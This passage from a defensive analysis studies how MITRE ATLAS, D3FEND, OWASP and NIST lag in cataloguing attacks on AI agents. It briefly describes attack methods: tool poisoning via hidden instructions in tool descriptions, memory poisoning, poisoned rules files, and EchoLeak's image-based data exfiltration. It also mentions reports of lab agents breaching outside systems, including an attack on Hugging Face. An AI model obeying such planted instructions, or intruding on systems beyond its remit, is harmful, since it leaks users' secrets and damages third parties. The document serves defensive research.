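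The delay caused by an older entry is also hard to measure. Nearly every attack on an agent in these taxonomies involves prompt injection, which already had an entry, so there are almost no attacks without a fitting entry to compare against.

### How much evidence editors ask for

MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS before it is known to have been used in a real attack. Some of the oldest entries in ATLAS cover attackers who study a victim's published research to learn what AI it uses. MITRE dates the sub-techniques for academic journals and technical blogs to 13 May 2021 and still rates both as Feasible, the lowest level, so there was presumably no stronger evidence for them when they were added. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which MITRE rates as Realized, has the same creation date.

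Tool poisoning also fits this explanation poorly, because the first disclosure already showed it working on a commercial product. The postmark-mcp backdoor may have helped prompt MITRE's entry six or seven months later, but MITRE then added a separate entry for poisoned descriptions, which it rates only as Demonstrated.

Evidence seems to matter more in ATT&CK, which requires that real adversaries have used a technique. SCYTHE, a security vendor, reports that the April 2026 release added an AI-orchestrated campaign and techniques such as "Query Public AI Services", which reflect attackers' use of AI tools in documented operations. Prompt injection, an attack on AI systems, entered ATT&CK in October, 1,084 days after it entered ATLAS.

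The stricter rule could explain that gap. Another possible reason is that ATT&CK's editors considered prompt injection outside their scope, because MITRE created ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Both explanations would produce the same delay, and MITRE's release notes don't show which is right.

OWASP explains what slows its updates more clearly than any other maintainer does. Its web list relies mainly on test results from companies that scan applications for weaknesses. Researchers first have to find a weakness and work out how to test for it. Toolmakers then automate the test and run it on enough applications to produce useful data. OWASP says that building new tests into tools and processes takes "weeks to years", and that years may pass before anyone can test a weakness reliably at scale.

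Sorting the results takes time too. OWASP's team spent several months grouping weaknesses for the 2025 edition and says it could have continued longer. The edition draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications, some of it from tests as far back as 2021.

To offset the delay, OWASP fills only eight of the ten places from the data and lets a survey of practitioners choose the other two. For example, survey respondents overwhelmingly voted software supply chain failures a top concern, but the category had the fewest occurrences in the data. OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing for these failures. The category had the highest average scores for impact and ease of exploitation.

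The limit of ten broad risks is a more likely cause of the lags in OWASP's LLM list than slow testing. A vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking, so practitioners could have voted for a new attack long before any scanner detected it.

### Server-side request forgery in the web Top 10

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) entered OWASP's web list through the survey. In this attack, the attacker gives a web application an address, which can be inside the company's network, and the application fetches it without checking where it leads. A firewall that would block the attacker may let the request through because it comes from the company's own server. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness by going through Microsoft Teams.

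van der Stock, Glas and colleagues (2021) released the edition with the new category on 24 September 2021. They credit the SSRF entry to Orange Tsai, a security researcher. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) explains that SSRF came first in the survey, although testers found it in only 2.72% of the applications they checked.

SSRF was already common when it got its own category. OWASP counted 9,503 occurrences in its test data and 385 CVE records, but it added the category only because of the survey.

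SSRF kept its own entry for one edition. In the 2025 list, OWASP moved it into Broken Access Control, the category for failures to enforce what a user may do. SecurityWeek (2025) reported the change that November, when OWASP published a near-final draft for comment. In 2021, OWASP had said it hoped a narrow new entry would draw attention to the problem and could later join a larger category.

An attack that has its own entry in a ten-item list can later lose it. Someone who looked only at the 2025 categories might conclude that SSRF never had one. MITRE also merges entries, but a merged attack can keep its own heading as a sub-technique, as the publishing of poisoned agent tools apparently did.

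When a list comes out every three or four years, its editors have time to collect data, and training courses and testing tools can follow it without constant changes. But the long gap between updates is a bigger problem for AI agents, because the attacks and the products change so quickly. The Model Context Protocol did not exist until November 2024, so a list updated every four years could easily have left it out for its first few years.

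### Vendors with ready-made lists

Zenity reports that it contributed 14 of the 15 techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025. Its ready-made catalogue may have shortened the lag, but this is an inference from thin evidence.

| Attack | Entry in ATLAS | Contributor | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned instruction files | Modify AI Agent Configuration (broad coverage) | Zenity | 196 days |
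| Memory poisoning | Memory (own entry) | Zenity | 273 to 638 days |
| Tool poisoning | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (own entry) | None identified | 363 days |
| Zero-click theft, from May 2023 | LLM Response Rendering (own entry) | None identified | 685 to 715 days |
| Poisoned instruction files | None apparent | None identified | At least 500 days |

The two entries from Zenity generally came sooner, but their time ranges overlap with the others, and the fastest entry only broadly matches its exploit. Memory poisoning could have taken longer than tool poisoning, depending on which date in 2024 is used as its starting point.

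A vendor's backing isn't enough to get an attack into a taxonomy quickly. Invariant Labs and Pillar both sell security products and publicised the attacks they found, but neither attack quickly got its own entry. Zenity, by contrast, offered short definitions written much like ATLAS techniques, which probably saved MITRE's editors a good deal of drafting. If so, a research team could get an entry sooner by submitting a draft of it along with its findings.

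This cause is hard to isolate for AI Service API, the technique inspired by the SesameOp backdoor. Zenity helped with the case study (Zenity, 2026), but the research behind it was already public, and the method had no obvious match among the older techniques. Any of these could have helped the technique enter the taxonomy, and one example can't show which did.

In exchange for this help, the vendor gains influence, because it can propose names for attacks and the boundaries between them. Buyers may then compare security products by how many of the listed techniques each one covers, which favours a company whose product already follows the same divisions. This is an inference about incentives, and nothing in the published record shows that Zenity abused its position.

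Vendors also help write NIST's taxonomy. AI 100-2 has six authors, two of whom work for Cisco, which bought the AI security company Robust Intelligence. Cisco describes the 2025 edition as a partnership between Robust Intelligence, NIST and the UK AI Security Institute. In slides about that edition, Vassilev says its new index should help industry build products that check compliance. Companies that help write a taxonomy may therefore also sell tools based on it.

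The companies that supply test data for OWASP's web list include Veracode, Semgrep and Contrast Security, all of which sell security testing. A weakness that their tools can't detect will barely appear in the data, so they can affect the list without lobbying for a category. OWASP runs its survey partly to correct for this.

MITRE credits about 60 people and organisations in the April 2026 release of ATT&CK, from security companies such as ESET and Sophos to banks and government agencies. Any one company would therefore find it harder to shape an ATT&CK release than the September 2025 ATLAS release, for which a single partner supplied nearly all the new techniques.

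On balance, vendors' help with drafting entries seems worth accepting. Once a draft becomes an entry, anyone can check it against the research. If no company drafts an entry for an attack because none sells a defence against it, the omission is harder to notice. MITRE could reduce the risk of such omissions by publishing the proposals it rejects or hasn't yet reviewed.

### Incidents in the news

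Public attention can lead to a report within days, as it did with OpenClaw. Cunningham and Dotter announced a rapid-response process with which MITRE intends to repeat that speed, but the only evidence of any effect on ATLAS entries comes from OpenClaw.

Publicity does not always make an update fast. EchoLeak was widely reported in June 2025, but MITRE took 384 days to add a case study. OWASP named it after 181 days, in an agentic list that was already in preparation and would presumably have come out that winter anyway. Attention may have affected OWASP's choice of example more than its publication date.

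ExecutiveGov traces the incident practices that NIST issued in October 2026 to the White House's AI Action Plan, published about 15 months earlier, in July 2025. In the plan, the White House told NIST to include AI in existing guidance on incident response, and NIST describes the practices as progress on that recommendation. The work had started before the news in summer 2026 that laboratories' own agents had entered outside systems, though that news may have hurried the final stage.

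### Staff and money

MITRE and NIST both had a difficult 2025. *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025) reported that MITRE would cut 442 jobs in Virginia, about 4% of its workforce of 10,000, by 3 June. The cuts followed the Trump administration's announcement that it was cancelling more than $28 million in contracts. The 11 cancelled contracts were with bodies such as the Internal Revenue Service and the National Institutes of Health, and the article describes none of them as funding ATLAS.

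The release dates give no sign that the cuts slowed ATLAS. MITRE updated it three times in 2024 and four times between August and November 2025, after the layoffs were due to finish. This may be partly because member companies pay for the research centre behind much of the recent work. Their funding would protect ATLAS from cuts in federal contracts, but it also makes MITRE more dependent on its partners.

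MITRE's contract to run CVE, the register of individual flaws, nearly lapsed in April 2025, but the government extended it for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. A lapse would have affected taxonomies indirectly, because OWASP uses CVE records to score the risks in its web list. Since the contract didn't lapse, this episode can't explain any of the measured lags.

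Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2025 that NIST's Computer Security Division had lost more than 20% of its federal employees, including its chief and two group leaders. A former official from another department predicted that the number and scope of NIST research projects that industry could use would shrink significantly.

By early 2026, NIST had lost more than 700 positions, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The Information Technology Laboratory, which contains the division, had lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Its director, Kevin Stine, said the constraints had forced the laboratory to focus on fewer priorities. He ranked emerging technologies first and promised them adequate resources, which suggests that AI work should have suffered less than the laboratory's other work.

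NIST officials measured only one effect of the staff losses, which was on the programme that checks products the government uses to encrypt data. A recent sample of 30 checks took an average of 348 days each. The programme had cut its backlog from almost two years in 2020 to about six months. David Hawes, who manages it, said it made this progress despite the staff losses and that the queue would be much shorter without them. Fewer staff therefore does not always mean a longer wait, since better methods can offset part of the loss.

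The timing of the missed update to AI 100-2 is consistent with the cuts having caused it, but the first gap between editions was 80 days longer than a year, and most of that gap came before the cuts began. None of the three departing leaders whom Cybersecurity Dive names is an author of AI 100-2. But the author team is so small that a change in one person's job or workload could delay an edition.

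The amount of research may be as much of a problem as the number of staff. Vassilev reports that, as of July 2024, a search for papers on attacks against machine learning returned more than 11,354 published since 2021. Skimming them at ten minutes each would take one person almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of work. He doesn't say that this delays the report, but a taxonomy based on a literature review must become harder to update as the literature grows.

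NIST named the US AI Safety Institute as a partner in maintaining AI 100-2, and one of the report's authors worked there. The institute's successor, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has lost two leaders soon after they started. The White House removed one in April 2026 after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and Chris Fall left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

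In June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The turnover might explain why a taxonomy update would be late, but this order doesn't. It concerned model assessments, and the centre still helped to write the incident practices published in October.

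CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would double this, and that its sponsor thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year. He cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason to act quickly. He and the White House's science director talked mainly about testing models, so AI 100-2 might get none of the extra money.

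## What follows from a late entry, and from an early one?

A late entry matters most to people who take their list of attacks from a taxonomy, because they may never test for an attack that isn't listed. Even after an attack gets an entry, its defences can take months to be listed. In July 2026, ATLAS still linked no mitigation to tool poisoning, and D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, listed none for it in late August. Some defenders, however, acted on disclosures months before a taxonomy named the attack. MITRE may later merge or rename an entry it publishes early, and tools that refer to the old entry then need updating.

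### Tests and tools built from a taxonomy

In July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation called AI Red Team, which explains how an organisation should plan attacks on its own AI systems. MITRE tells planners to pick relevant attacks from ATLAS and rank them by likelihood and severity. A team that worked this way in autumn 2025 would have found no technique for poisoned tools there, and might not have tested for them. But MITRE also tells teams to examine the whole system, including an agent's memory and tools, and to revise their plans as new threat intelligence arrives, so a careful team could have found the attack without an entry.

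MISP, an open-source platform where organisations exchange information about attacks, also uses ATLAS. In November 2024, the MISP tag list at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, included ATLAS techniques with their identifiers. If an attack has no tag, two analysts may describe it in different words, and a search for one description will miss the other report. Someone also has to keep this copy of the ATLAS techniques up to date, as CIRCL did in February 2025.

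ATT&CK has a more developed set of tests in Atomic Red Team, a library of small attack tests arranged by ATT&CK technique. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) announced a way to see which techniques have no test yet, so that contributors can write the missing ones. An attack that ATT&CK doesn't list can't appear among those techniques, so contributors looking through them wouldn't notice that it also lacks a test.

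MITRE is developing similar tests for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that the first scenarios were prompt injection attacks on organisations' chatbots. They don't mention a test for tool poisoning, which already had its own ATLAS entry. MITRE planned to release the tests' code and add it to Caldera, its software for imitating attackers. MITRE also plans an AI agent that will draw its knowledge from the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, a searchable version of the taxonomy. Anyone who relied on that agent could miss an attack that ATLAS lacks.

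Procurement questionnaires can have the same gaps. A buyer who asks only whether a product covers OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications won't learn whether it checks tool descriptions. It is hard to find out how many buyers rely on such questions.

### Mitigations in ATLAS

ATLAS lists mitigations separately from techniques and links each one to the techniques it helps against. The July 2026 file links 37 mitigations to techniques, but none to AI Agent Tool Poisoning or its three sub-techniques. The table compares this with other techniques relevant to the three exploit classes and memory poisoning.

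| ATLAS technique | Created | Mitigations linked in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering | 15 April 2025 | None |
| AML.T0080.000, Memory | 30 September 2025 | Memory Hardening; AI Red Team |
| AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration | 30 September 2025 | AI Red Team |
| AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 30 September 2025 | Eight, including human approval and limits on permissions |
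| AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | 25 November 2025 | Generative AI Guardrails |
| AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | 30 March 2026 | None |
| AML.T0110.000, Definition and Instructions | 31 July 2026 | None |

MITRE created the mitigation Memory Hardening 29 days after the technique for memory poisoning. It created AI Red Team, the only mitigation listed for Modify AI Agent Configuration in the July file, 294 days after that technique. The file doesn't date the links between techniques and mitigations, so MITRE may have added some of them later than these figures suggest, or removed earlier ones.

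The empty row for LLM Response Rendering is surprising, since the technique covers the image trick behind EchoLeak and was 472 days old by the end of July. An application can stop the trick by refusing to load outside images. MITRE does cover this kind of leak under a broader technique, LLM Data Leakage, where it tells red teams to plant fake secrets in a system's data and try to extract them, including through "rendered output". A reader who opened only LLM Response Rendering wouldn't see that advice.

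Tool poisoning has a similar problem. For compromised agent tools in the supply chain (AML.T0010.005), MITRE tells red teams to introduce an untrusted tool or tool definition under controlled conditions, then check whether the organisation verifies the tool's source, reviews it and limits its permissions. This would be a good way to test defences against a poisoned tool description.

MITRE recommends that registries counter the publication of poisoned tools (AML.T0115.002) by scanning uploaded packages for malicious code and vulnerabilities. That scan could easily miss a malicious sentence in plain English.

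### D3FEND's empty pages

D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the digital artifacts they both act on, such as files or network traffic. If an attack changes a certain kind of file and a defence checks that kind of file, D3FEND can infer that the defence is relevant. MITRE offers a diagram tool that lets users explore these inferences for their own systems. D3FEND cannot infer which defences are relevant to an attack that has no artifacts.

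MITRE's D3FEND page for AI Agent Tool Poisoning listed no artifacts on 24 August 2026, and its page titled *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* listed none on 25 August. On both pages, MITRE invited readers to contribute some.

The pages were probably still empty in the autumn. As of 30 November, the latest D3FEND data release in MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* (2026) was dated 31 August, and the log lists no new artifact mappings for ATLAS in that release.

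ATLAS techniques also take time to reach D3FEND. MITRE imported ATLAS version 5.1.1 on 16 December 2025 and version 2026.06 on 31 July 2026, 227 days later. AI Agent Tool Poisoning was added in the second import, 123 days after it entered ATLAS and 486 days after Invariant Labs disclosed it. Its D3FEND page listed no defences.

The second import also happened before MITRE's July changes, so it used the older, narrower wording of the tool poisoning entry and lacked the new sub-technique for poisoned descriptions.

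According to the log, MITRE added ATT&CK's techniques for industrial control systems to D3FEND in December 2025 and a large set of artifact mappings for them 227 days later, in July 2026. At that pace, tool poisoning would get its artifact mappings in mid-March 2027, almost two years after the disclosure. This projection is rough because it rests on one case and MITRE may give ATLAS a higher or lower priority.

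### Mappings between OWASP, ATLAS and ATT&CK

An ATLAS technique can have a dedicated field for its ATT&CK counterpart, so software can match the two automatically. The July file has no such field for OWASP and lists OWASP pages only as references, so matching ATLAS techniques to OWASP risks requires a separate mapping.

OWASP's 2026 LLM list includes a mapping to ATLAS, but such a mapping can go out of date quickly. The list is dated 3 August 2026, three days after AML.T0115, which combines three older entries on publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools. Any mapping to those older entries would have been out of date from the start, though it is unconfirmed whether OWASP mapped any risk to them. If the next edition takes another 21 months and MITRE keeps to its monthly schedule, ATLAS will have had about 21 more releases by then.

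References from ATLAS to OWASP can go out of date just as quickly. On 31 July, MITRE added a mitigation that limits the resources an AI task can use, and cited OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption as LLM10:2025. In OWASP's list of 3 August, unbounded consumption is sixth and careless output handling is tenth. The citation still identifies the right risk because it includes the year, but a test labelled only "LLM10" could now refer to either of these unrelated risks.

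MITRE has the same difficulty with its own catalogues. According to its release notes, it split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment on 28 April 2026, after publishing its reasons in March. The ATLAS file from the end of July still has a Defense Evasion tactic, linked to TA0005, ATT&CK's identifier for the tactic before the split.

### Acting before there is an entry

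Defenders can act before a taxonomy covers an exploit. GitHub's warning about hidden text came 44 days after Pillar disclosed the Rules File Backdoor, and 152 days before ATLAS added its configuration technique. *MCPTox* introduced a test for tool poisoning in August 2025, about five months before ATLAS first mentioned poisoned agent tools. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public knew about it.

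These examples show that early action is possible, but they come from a large software platform, a research team and a vendor that received a private report. An ordinary company with two security staff may hear about an attack much later, perhaps when an auditor asks. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a sample of companies after an attack on agents is disclosed and records when each one added a check and what prompted it, so it remains uncertain how much harm a late entry does.

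Waiting for a vendor's patch doesn't always work either, since Cursor and GitHub declined to treat the Rules File Backdoor as a flaw in their products.

A better argument for patience is that general controls can limit an attack nobody has named yet. In October 2025, MITRE added mitigations for agents to ATLAS, including giving tools only the permissions they need, requiring human approval for an agent's actions, and restricting tool use once untrusted data enters the prompt. An agent without access to a private key can't leak it, whether the malicious instructions come from an email or a tool description.

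But general controls can fail in ways that a more specific entry might warn about. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the dialog hid the stolen key. A developer could have added human approval and still shipped that weakness. Invariant Labs recommended fixes such as showing the full description and checking it for changes, which are hard to infer from a general instruction to ask for approval.

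### When entries move

AML.T0104, the entry for publishing poisoned agent tools, lasted about five months before the apparent merger. Any scanner rule or report template that used its identifier then had to be updated with a new one. A company that counted its coverage automatically might have found the new technique listed as uncovered because its rule still referred to a technique that no longer existed.

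This is a drawback of adding entries early, but waiting doesn't guarantee stability. AML.T0019 and AML.T0058, which appear to be the older entries for poisoned datasets and models, are also missing from the July file. ATT&CK used Defense Evasion for years before splitting it. OWASP revises its web list only every three or four years, yet it removed server-side request forgery as a separate category after one edition.

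Renaming an entry causes less trouble than merging it, as long as tools rely on identifiers. AML.T0001 is "Search for Publicly Available Adversarial Vulnerability Analysis" in CIRCL's 2024 list and "Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis" in the July 2026 file, but an old tag with that identifier still leads to the right technique.

The problems caused by an early entry seem easier to manage than those caused by a late one. Someone who notices an outdated identifier can replace it quickly, but a team that works only from the taxonomy has no way to notice a missing entry. That favours early publication, provided the taxonomy's maintainers also tell users when an entry moves.

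### Combining speed with stability

OWASP and MITRE already use several methods that allow early publication without constant changes to a stable list. NIST uses fewer in AI 100-2.

| Method | OWASP | MITRE | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional entries | MCP Top 10 beta; public drafts of other lists | No separate provisional status apparent in ATLAS | Public draft of the first edition |
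| Evidence labels | None confirmed for individual risks | Maturity labels in ATLAS | None |
| Dated incidents beside the list | Reports on agentic security | ATLAS case studies and rapid-response reports | None confirmed |
| Machine-readable change log | None confirmed | ATT&CK | None confirmed |

Provisional entries let toolmakers start early. LatticeFlow AI and Cycode both recommended defences for tool poisoning based on OWASP's beta list. But a beta can last indefinitely, and users then don't know whether to build on it. It would help if the editors promised to confirm, merge or withdraw each provisional entry within a year.

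MITRE's maturity labels help users decide which attacks to deal with first. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter for them on the ATLAS website, and software can read them from the data file. The labels rate the evidence for an attack, not the stability of its entry. For example, MITRE rated Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts as Realized in the same release that introduced it. A mark for provisional entries would therefore have to be separate from the maturity label.

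A dated case study can describe an attack without changing the list of techniques. MITRE's case study on the Rules File Backdoor gave that attack a searchable description while it had no entry of its own. But case studies can be slow. The one on EchoLeak, for example, took more than a year. They would work better as an early record if MITRE published a short version within weeks and mapped the steps later.

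ATT&CK handles moved entries best. Each release includes a JSON change log that software can read. The release notes for version 20 distinguish between revoked entries, which another entry replaces, deprecated entries, which have no replacement, and deleted entries, which are no longer in the data. A tool could automatically switch from a revoked technique to its replacement and ask a person to review a deprecated one. In the same release, MITRE restored a deprecated technique for mobile devices that had last appeared in version 11.

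MITRE's *ATLAS Data* also includes a change log, but it is written in free text, so software can't reliably determine which identifier replaced another. ATLAS needs a structured log more than ATT&CK does, because ATLAS now changes monthly, while ATT&CK has major releases only twice a year. For the July merger, three lines would probably have been enough, each giving an old identifier and its replacement.
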